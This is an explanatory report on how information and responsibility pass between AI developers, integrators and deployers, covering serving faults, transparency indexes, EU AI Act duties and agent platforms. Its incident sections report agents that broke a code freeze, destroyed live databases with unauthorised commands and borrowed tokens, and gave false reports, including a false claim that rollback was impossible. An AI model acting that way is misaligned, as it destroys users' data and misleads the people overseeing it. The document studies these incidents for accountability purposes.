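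The share of people affected was larger. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If errors were independent, even the original rate of 0.8% would give somebody who sends 45 requests about a 30% chance of at least one. But they were not independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later ones from the same conversation tended to go there too, so one user could get many poor answers while a colleague got none.

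Two more faults arrived on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. It sometimes excluded the most probable token when the model chose its next one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

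Some users complained of a decline in Claude's quality in early August, but Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had not picked up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and so still gets a good score. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic.

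The reports also contradicted one another because the faults affected some access routes more than others. On Amazon Bedrock the first fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's cloud less than 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect those platforms. A bank that used Claude through Google would probably have found nothing wrong and could reasonably have dismissed the complaints. The access route mattered again in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes behind those complaints did not affect the API.

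The limits on engineers' access to conversations then slowed the diagnosis, because engineers needed to see bad answers together with the requests that had produced them. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long this delay was. Weak tests, overlapping faults and inconsistent symptoms also caused delay, so nobody can say that open access to conversations would have saved even a day. For roughly the first three weeks, before the investigation began, the main obstacle was recognising that anything was wrong.

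Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and the fix reached every platform by 18 September. Anthropic reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September. The faults lowered the quality of answers, and Anthropic reports no serious harm from them. A failure that produced confident, plausible errors might have drawn fewer complaints and lasted longer.

Afterwards Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, decided to run them continuously on the live service, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting poor answers. A Claude Code user's report alerts Anthropic and makes it easier for engineers to look at the conversation. But a claims handler's complaint goes to the bank, and then perhaps to the integrator. The developer receives the complaint and the conversation only if one of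 them forwards both.

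## What a deployer can learn about a model it did not build

The bank sees how its claims turn out, but most of what it knows about the model comes from other companies' documents and from trying out the assistant. Much of the documentation reaches the bank through the integrator, which may have shortened it.

### What developers publish

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually describes the tests the developer ran before release, some of the results and the safeguards the developer added. Technical documentation covers more practical matters, such as which inputs the model accepts, how much text fits into one request and which uses the developer forbids.

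The system card is the more likely of the two to describe a failure mode. But developers write system cards for everyone, so they focus on dangers to the public and standard tests of ability. A card may well cover how the model handles long documents in general, but probably not how often it gets refund decisions wrong in long case files, because the developer had no reason to test that.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 58 in 2024, but much of that fall may come from the scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the group of companies had changed. Some of the results bear directly on what a deployer can find out:

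| Information | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well the model's safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| A protocol for numbering and retiring versions | 7 |

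The zero matters because a model trained on the test questions will score better on them than on new work. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between capabilities and risks to commercial incentives, since good capability results help sell a model while reports of risks may invite lawsuits.

The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, so a bank can learn more by choosing its supplier carefully. But it might have to give up some capability, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index also awards points for disclosing information whether or not a particular customer could use it, and it assessed the flagship models of May 2025, which have since been replaced by newer ones.

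### Accuracy figures and the Epic sepsis model

The instructions for use that come with a finished product can be more useful to a deployer than a system card because the vendor that writes them knows what the product is for. The vendor can report how accurate the product is at that task and which inputs it handles badly. But an accuracy figure depends on whose cases the vendor tested and what it counted as a success.

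Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, offers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The company developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

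Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In an independent test published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

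The practical results were worse than one might expect from that number. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Much of the difference seems to come from timing. The Michigan team counted only scores from before sepsis began, since a warning is of little use afterwards. When they included scores from the three hours after onset, the figure rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have noticed the illness and ordered tests or drugs, which a model can detect in the record. Epic's figure could therefore be correct and still mislead a hospital that wanted early warnings.

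The test covered a single hospital, and the model may have done better elsewhere. But the researchers could find the problem without seeing inside the model, as long as they had its scores, the patients' outcomes and the skill to compare them. A large teaching hospital has all three, but a small one may not. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

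### What the deployer's own tests can find

A deployer that cannot run a study of that size can still learn a lot from a few realistic tests. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an emergency call centre in an American city of 900,000 people. The centre had begun to accept text messages in 55 languages, which software translates for the dispatcher. The company that supplies the software advertises that it uses Microsoft's cloud for translation, but had given the centre's staff no evaluation data. The staff said Microsoft gave no access to the underlying model or its training data. Despite repeated attempts, the researchers could not establish exactly what kind of model it was.

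In September 2025, two of the researchers visited the centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali and brought phrases from real text messages. The system was meant to handle only the Modern Standard form of Arabic, which people rarely use in texts, and it had difficulty with dialect words and spellings. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. One of the colleagues was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

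The visit was too small to produce an error rate, but it showed that the useful knowledge lay outside the model. Natural-language researchers know that translation software handles dialects poorly, and local Nepali speakers know how they write to one another. The call centre's staff knew neither of these things until the visitors arrived. They could not have learned of the problem from the supplier's list of 55 languages, because it included both Arabic and Nepali.

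The bank could run a similar test on past disputes whose correct outcome it already knows. At the invented example's error rates (4% in very long files, 0.01% in all others), the bank should find about 20 errors if it tries the assistant on 500 of its own old cases with very long files. If it instead uses 500 short sample cases from the integrator's demonstration, it has a 95% chance of finding none.

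The test can work even if the bank doesn't suspect file length, as long as its test cases resemble its real ones. But because all the bank's files are long, the test cannot show that length is the cause. The bank would learn enough to stop using the assistant, but not that splitting the files might solve the problem.

Integrators are often better equipped to run such tests, but they do not always do so. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Most developers knew what could go wrong, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially early on, when they prepared a project and chose a model. The developers complained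 of poor documentation, a lack of standard tests and, above all, too little guidance. The study left out safety-critical fields with strict engineering rules, so an integrator that sells to banks may be more careful.

### Explanations that pass through several companies

When a single decision looks wrong, the bank may want to know why the assistant made it. The model's own explanation is unreliable. A popular tool called LIME offers another method, which works without access to the model's internals. It changes the input slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula indicate which parts of the input mattered most in that decision.

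Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens to these explanations when different companies own different parts of a system. In their example, an employer uses a hiring tool that depends on other companies' software to extract text from CVs and predict each candidate's quality. The employer cannot examine those companies' models, so it combines their explanations with its own by multiplying the weights, following the chain rule of calculus. If a small change in the CV raises the quality score by 2 points, and each point raises the final rating by 3, the change raises the rating by 6.

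Each company estimates its weights from a limited number of trials, so every weight is slightly wrong, and multiplying them compounds the errors. For a simple chain of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on the expected squared error of the final explanation, E<sub>d</sub>:

E<sub>d</sub> ≤ C<sup>d−1</sup> E<sub>1</sub> + K (1 + C + … + C<sup>d−2</sup>)

E<sub>1</sub> is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs and how noisy the estimates are. When C is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For example, if C is 2 and E<sub>1</sub> and K are both 1, the limit is 3 for a chain of two models and 15 for a chain of four. Real errors can be smaller, but the proof also shows that no lower limit would hold in general.

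The researchers then simulated chains of different lengths and widths, where width is the number of suppliers that feed each model. They used small neural networks and artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 runs, they compared two explanations for each of 100 cases, one assembled from the suppliers' explanations and one computed by testing the whole system at once.

They measured whether the two explanations pointed in the same direction (cosine similarity), how far apart their weights were (mean squared error) and how much more a rejected applicant would have to change to reverse the decision by following the assembled explanation (recourse error). As chains became longer and wider, agreement on direction declined, the median gap between the weights grew and recourse error consistently increased. The only exception was that the smallest gaps between weights shrank slightly in larger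 chains.

None of the simulated models was a language model, and each explanation used only 50 or 100 trials. Real explanations can use thousands, so they may start with smaller errors. A result in the same direction is still plausible for other chains, because it follows from the multiplication.

A company at the end of the chain can avoid the problem by testing the whole system from outside, but this is expensive. At 1,000 trials per explanation, explaining all of the bank's 1,000 daily disputes would take a million extra requests a day. The bank could afford it for a few contested cases. But even a perfect explanation of one refund would show only which passages in the file influenced it. The bank would need to look at many cases together to learn that the model goes wrong in 4% of long files.

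### When the product changes after the tests

Everything a deployer learns about a product concerns a particular version of it. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, found this out in 2023 with a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders and written its replies in advance, and a company called Cass ran the software. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those who did not.

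In 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions, so Tessa was no longer limited to replies the researchers had written. The following spring NEDA prepared to close its human-staffed helpline while continuing to offer Tessa. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published advice Tessa had given her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder.

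NEDA took Tessa offline almost at once. Its chief executive told NPR, the American public radio network, that Cass had never informed the charity of the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. The head of Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Whichever account is right, NEDA could have stopped the chatbot at any time, but it was relying on a trial of the version used before the change, and it learned of the fault from a member of the public.

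Version pinning protects against one form of this problem. An integrator's software names a model in every request. If that name refers to whichever version is newest, the model can change without any action by the integrator. Pinning means naming a dated version that the developer promises not to change. The integrator can then test a new version alongside the old one and switch when it is satisfied.

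Pinning a version only postpones a change, because developers retire old versions. It also delays improvements, so if the developer fixes the fault with long files in a new version, a bank that has pinned the old one keeps making wrong refunds. Pinning keeps only the model constant, while the developer's filters and servers and the integrator's instructions can still change. The faults in Claude in 2025 came from Anthropic's servers and software, so a customer who had pinned a version could still have experienced them. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself has the most control, because nobody else can alter its copy.

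Even if Cass had pinned every model it used, NEDA would still have needed a contract requiring Cass to announce new features. A deployer can also protect itself by running the same test cases every week. If a change raised the bank's error rate from almost nothing to 4%, a test on 200 old disputes would reveal about eight errors. A rise from 0.5% to 1% would produce about two errors instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

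### What EU law requires suppliers to pass on

The EU's AI Act requires companies to pass some of this information from one to the next. The Act treats the integrator as the provider of the AI system it sells.

| Provision | Who must inform whom | What they must provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model informs integrators | Documentation that gives a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do | 2 August 2025; generally 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
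| Article 25(4) | Supplier of a model, tool, service or component informs the integrator of a high-risk system | The information, technical access and help that the integrator needs to comply, under a written agreement | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
| Article 13 | Integrator of a high-risk system informs the deployer | Instructions for use, with the system's accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances that create risks | As for Article 25(4) |

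The later dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties that would have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended *Article 113* sets the December 2027 date, and a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the 2028 date for products. The delay does not affect Article 53. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

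The bank's claims assistant may well fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and screening job applicants, but it does not mention disputed card payments. In that case only Article 53 would help, and it entitles the integrator, not the bank, to documentation.

The integrator may not receive much either. Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum contents of the documentation, which include the maximum size of the model's inputs but do not explicitly include test results. An integrator could therefore learn the longest file the model accepts without learning that its error rate rises 400-fold in long files. The article's general requirement of a "good understanding" might cover the error rate, but the developer initially decides what the phrase means.

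*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines these rules from the integrator's side. The team, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned the Act's main high-risk requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for a recruitment tool built on another company's model. One question is whether the company has identified any event in a third party's system that could trigger errors in its own. An integrator that uses a closed model may have no way to answer it.

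Punzi and colleagues point out that Annex XII covers only part of what developers must document under Annex XI, and omits the reasons for important design choices. The Annex XI documentation is for the AI Office and national authorities, so a regulator can obtain information that would help an integrator while knowing little about the integrator's product.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers developers a standard way to comply, the Model Documentation Form. Its entries include the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. Developers that sign the code also promise to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days, which helps integrators who know what to ask.

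The code is voluntary, and a developer that does not sign it can show compliance by other means. The form largely follows the two annexes, so Punzi and colleagues conclude that it leaves the main gaps open. Wan and colleagues found that signatories disclosed only slightly more than other developers, mostly about matters such as usage policies, but the scoring ended soon after the code appeared.

### What Article 25(4) leaves undefined

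For high-risk systems, the written agreement under Article 25(4) is supposed to supply what the standard documents lack. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how much the article leaves undecided. The paper appeared in June 2026 in a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. Apple, Microsoft and other member companies supported or contributed to the series, though the views are Schnurr's own. Their involvement is relevant because several of the paper's proposals would narrow suppliers' duties.

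The article requires a supplier to hand over information that reflects the state of the art and enables the integrator to comply, but it does not specify what that information must include. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues reported that it had not yet done so.

The article also leaves unclear who owes information to whom. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on a second company's general assistant, which runs on a third company's model. Read literally, the article requires an agreement between the first and third companies, which have no contract and may not know of each other. Schnurr would instead have each company collect what it needs from its own supplier, and only suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system would have duties under the article. This is more practical, but the article does not explain how companies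 should pass requests further up the chain.

It also means more hand-overs. Hopkins and colleagues argue that their result is a reason to be careful with any information that passes along a chain of AI companies. A sentence such as "errors rise sharply in files over 200 pages" would survive copying better than a set of numerical weights. But a company in the middle of the chain might leave that sentence out of its summary because it doesn't know which of its customers have long files.

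Suppliers also need to know which requests they may refuse. Schnurr argues that an integrator should be able to demand only what it needs for a specific legal duty, since a supplier with many customers could otherwise receive more speculative questions than it can handle. The integrator could ask more about components that have a greater effect on the whole system's risks, so the developer of the underlying model would owe it a lot of information. Until regulators explain how to measure that effect, a reluctant supplier can dispute almost any request.

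Some suppliers may prefer to avoid the duties entirely. Schnurr would let them do so by excluding high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. Schnurr warns that if the duties look excessive or uncertain, suppliers may withdraw from fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

Suppliers object to sharing information mainly because it could expose trade secrets. The Act's preamble says that sharing should not compromise them. Suppliers want to protect source code, model weights and internal documents, and may regard performance figures as sensitive because competitors could use them. Attackers could also exploit details of a model's weaknesses.

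Schnurr proposes choosing the channel according to how sensitive the information is. A supplier could publish general facts about a component and share test results with individual customers under confidentiality agreements. It could show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it and keep it secret. Disclosure to a regulator is legally difficult because Article 25(4) only obliges the supplier to inform the integrator. A third party could work under an ordinary contract, but if it reported only that the supplier manages its risks properly, the integrator still would not know when the model fails.

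For many failure modes, the conflict is smaller than the objection implies. A developer can warn that errors increase with file length, for example, without revealing its code, weights or training data. The warning could help fraudsters who pad their claims, so the developer has reason to send it to customers in confidence instead of publishing it.

Schnurr suggests that suppliers might share, among other things, how performance varies between inputs and what may trigger a decline. That would cover the bank's problem. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send such information unprompted when the recipient may not know it exists, and that integrators request whatever depends on their own circumstances. A supplier has to stay in contact with every company that builds a high-risk system on its product to send warnings unprompted, but a developer that sells through a cloud host may not know who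 those companies are.

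## Agent platforms and the longer chain of parties

Companies usually share documents and warnings with others they have a contract with, but an agent also deals with companies outside those contracts. Each tool it calls may come from a different supplier, and a website it visits may belong to someone who has never heard of the developer or the bank.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of the bank claims that a £400 television never arrived. The integrator, which made the claims assistant, has given it a web browser and a connector, software from another company that links the assistant to the bank's refund system.

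The integrator's software sends the model the case file and a list of the tools, and the model replies with a request to open the courier's tracking page. The page lists two parcels: the television, which arrived, and a cable, which the courier took back to the shop. The model confuses the two and sends a refund request. The connector checks that the request carries a valid access token (in effect a password for software) and that the amount is within the bank's limit, and the bank then pays.

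| Step | Who holds a record | Who could stop it | Who could recognise the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks to open the tracking page | Developer or host; integrator | Developer, host, integrator, bank | Nobody, since nothing is wrong yet |
| Browser loads the page | Integrator; courier, as one visit among many | Integrator, bank, or courier by blocking the visit | Nobody, for the same reason |
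| Model confuses the parcels and asks for a refund | Developer or host; integrator | Developer, host, integrator, bank | Anybody who compares the request with the page |
| Connector passes on the refund | Connector provider: account, amount, time | Connector provider, integrator, bank | Nobody, from that record alone |
| Bank pays | Bank | Bank, while it can still reverse the payment | Shopkeeper; a handler who opens the page |

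The developer's record of the third step may contain enough to spot the mistake, because the request includes the text of the tracking page. But it is one request among millions, and a classifier that looks for dangerous content would not flag text about a parcel. The connector provider could refuse the payment but sees only a valid request for £400. The courier knows that the television arrived but not that anyone is claiming otherwise. The bank is best placed because it can intervene at every step, but a handler would have to open the tracking page in the few seconds before the payment goes through.

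### What separate API calls reveal

Every exchange between the integrator's software and the model is a separate API request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates what a developer can learn from such requests. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. They had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, using the instructions and conversation history that came with it.

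Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. The researchers could not read the calls because of privacy rules, so they relied on Claude's ratings. Checks against other data showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower.

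Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same agent session. Its researchers could see an agent order a financial trade but could not tell whether the trade went through or was only a test. They also could not see whether a person later checked the result in the customer's own software. In the television case, the developer could read the history up to the refund request, if it kept the text, but would not learn that the assistant had made the same mistake in three other cases that week.

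Anthropic makes both the model and the agent in Claude Code, so it can follow whole sessions and study how people supervise the agent. Newer users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks.

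A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but it too was limited to the company's own product. Anthropic therefore knows much more about oversight in programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works, than about oversight at a bank, where checking a decision may take as long as making it.

### Control of 30 agents

Customers may find little public information about who controls an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each on matters such as the underlying model, stop controls and safety tests. The researchers used public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct it, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

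The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Enterprise agents, the kind a bank would buy, lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. A company may run tests without publishing them, and a large bank could ask for the results before signing a contract.

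Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Most of the other companies rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a card for one of those models does not cover the tools, memory and permissions that somebody else adds.

Staufer and colleagues describe control of AI agents as fragmented. The company behind an agent often controls only some of its parts, such as the model, the tools, the design or the place where it runs, and no company has much control over outside tools. Apart from those tools, OpenAI controls nearly all of ChatGPT Agent. It trains the model, writes the software around it and runs the agent on a virtual computer it hosts. If OpenAI found that the model made mistakes at online checkouts, it could retrain the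 model or change the software. It already requires the user's approval at checkout.

HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, has less control over its Breeze agents. They run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure them by filling in templates. Customers decide whether an action needs approval, and an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without it. Customers make these choices without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every use. The researchers also found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent. The same was true of three other agents, though 20 of the 30 had a documented pause or stop control. EU law treats the model and the system in such a product separately, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that different companies may be responsible for each.

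Accidents can still happen when one company makes both the model and the agent. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes what appears to be the same loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder appear in a second place. After an accident, a company like Anthropic can make repairs without the delay of handing the problem to another company.

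### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app there. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. That made Anthropic the developer, Replit the integrator and Lemkin the deployer.

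Lemkin posted about the project on X as it progressed. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent kept hiding faults with fake data and false reports. Lemkin had also ordered a code freeze, under which the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters but kept making changes.

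After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Its statement that it panicked is not a reliable explanation. The claim about the rollback was false and could have made the loss permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's claim. Replit's public documentation already described a rollback that covered databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

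Lemkin knew that the records were real and that nothing should change, but he could enforce the freeze only by typing instructions that the agent might not follow. He also did not know that the app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Replit knew because it had designed its platform that way. Replit could have separated test data from live data or blocked destructive commands, though it probably did not know how much this customer's records mattered.

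Anthropic could train its models to follow instructions more reliably. It may also have received requests that contained Lemkin's warnings, depending on how Replit bought access to the models. But Anthropic could not restore the database, and it could not have told from a request to delete some records that Replit kept test data and live data together.

On 20 July, Masad publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Replit would automatically give each app separate databases for development and live use, and would keep the agent out of the live one by default. It also improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode in which users could plan without changing anything. A Replit announcement carried by PulseAugur confirms that apps had previously used one database for both purposes. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now states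 that automatic snapshots include connected databases. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would make a code freeze enforceable.

The Stack was less sympathetic. It thought "production" was too grand a word for a hastily built pet project, and pointed out that Lemkin had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The lasting damage was small, but the agent would have had the same access if the app had been running a real business.

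### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

Nine months later, an agent deleted PocketOS data that businesses depended on. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026.

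PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the product used for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that held PocketOS's data. It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. The command, which Crane said took nine seconds, deleted the live database and, as far as PocketOS could tell, its backups.

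Both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without permission. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and, Crane says, did not know it could also delete data.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving at car rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports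 that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April and that the site had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Railway's account differs. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Abdelwahab answers Crane's complaint that every token gives access to everything by saying that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have protected PocketOS, because a token for managing the live product's web addresses would presumably still work on the live project. Railway would also have had to limit what the token could do there.

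Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer made them on its website, but it carried out deletions made through its API immediately. After the incident, it applied the same delay to the API.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Agent maker | Replit | Cursor |
| Company that stored the data | Replit | Railway |
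| Instruction the agent broke | Change nothing during the freeze | Take no destructive action without permission |
| Fact the customer did not know | Tests and live use shared a database | The token could delete live data |
| Company that knew it | Replit | Railway |
| Recovery | By the rollback that the agent had ruled out | By Railway, about three days later |
| Main change afterwards | Separate databases | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API |

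In both cases, the customer mainly lacked a fact about the platform, not the model. Lemkin and Crane could have learned from Anthropic's test results that an agent sometimes breaks its instructions, but not that a database was shared or a token had too much access. The companies that knew those facts could also have made the deletions harmless, and later did so without changing the model. This is less true of the bank's refund problem, where the missing fact is in the developer's files.

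Replit could change both the agent and the database, whereas Railway had no control over Cursor's agent, nor Cursor over Railway's API. But Railway's delay now protects its customers from any agent and from careless people. Such repairs protect only the platform's own customers, so Replit's separate databases did nothing for Railway's customers in 2026. The problem has recurred with a newer model. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data.

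The speed of agents also limits what better communication can achieve. Nobody at Anthropic, Cursor or Railway could have warned PocketOS within nine seconds. A 48-hour delay gives a customer time to notice that its data is missing and ask for it back, even if nobody understood the risk beforehand.

### Identifiers, logs and shared traces

To reconstruct the television refund, an investigator would need records from the developer or host, the integrator, the connector provider, the bank and the courier. An agent identifier would let the courier see that it was dealing with an agent and, ideally, whose agent it was. An activity log records what an agent did, including its instructions, tool calls, results and any human approvals. A shared trace attaches the same number to every request in a task, so that companies can match their logs.

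| Record | What the bank's case would leave | Who would read it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | "Claims assistant, from this integrator" | Courier, connector provider | 7 of 30 agents publish stable identifying details; 1 signs its requests |
| Activity log | The page the assistant read and the refund it requested | Integrator, bank | 10 of 30 show detailed steps; 6 show only a summary of the reasoning |
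| Shared trace | One case number in every company's log | Investigators at each company | No count; Anthropic could not reliably link API requests in February 2026 |

The figures for identifiers and logs describe the end of 2025 and come from Staufer and colleagues, who also found that 12 of the 30 agents offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a limit.

A website cannot rely on the name a visitor gives, because any program can give the same name. ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the index that solves this problem. It adds a digital signature to each request, which the website can check against a key OpenAI publishes. The signature proves where the request came from, but the courier still would not know that the request had anything to do with a refund.

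Identifying an agent has a commercial disadvantage, because websites can then block it. Six of the 30 agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is much like a human assistant and should have the same access. Agent makers will probably remain reluctant to identify their agents unless websites offer something in return.

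An identifier might have helped Railway, whose API treated the agent's command like one from a customer's ordinary software. With one, Railway could have required a person's approval for any deletion by an agent. But the agent at PocketOS wrote its own command and used a token it had found, so it could easily have left the identifier out. It is safer to require approval for every deletion, or to give agents tokens that cannot delete anything.

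Logs and traces raise more serious privacy objections, because a full log of the claims assistant contains customers' letters and payment histories. If every company in the chain received a copy, a leak at any one of them would expose the bank's customers. The companies could instead share only the case number and each keep its own text. The investigator would then have to ask each company for its part of the log, and the developer might already have deleted the prompts.

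Storing the logs is probably a smaller burden than reading them. Suppose each of the bank's 1,000 daily cases begins with a megabyte of text and takes 20 steps. Because every request repeats the case so far, storing every request in full would take at least 20 gigabytes a day, while storing each new piece of text once would take little more than one. At ten seconds for each of the 20,000 steps, a person would need about 56 hours to check one day of the assistant's work.

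The bank would therefore need software to choose which steps people look at, and that software could miss the confused parcels just as the model did. Anthropic also argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this slows the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic develops agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but given the 56 hours, it is probably right about routine steps. Approval is easier to justify for rare and irreversible steps, such as deleting a database.

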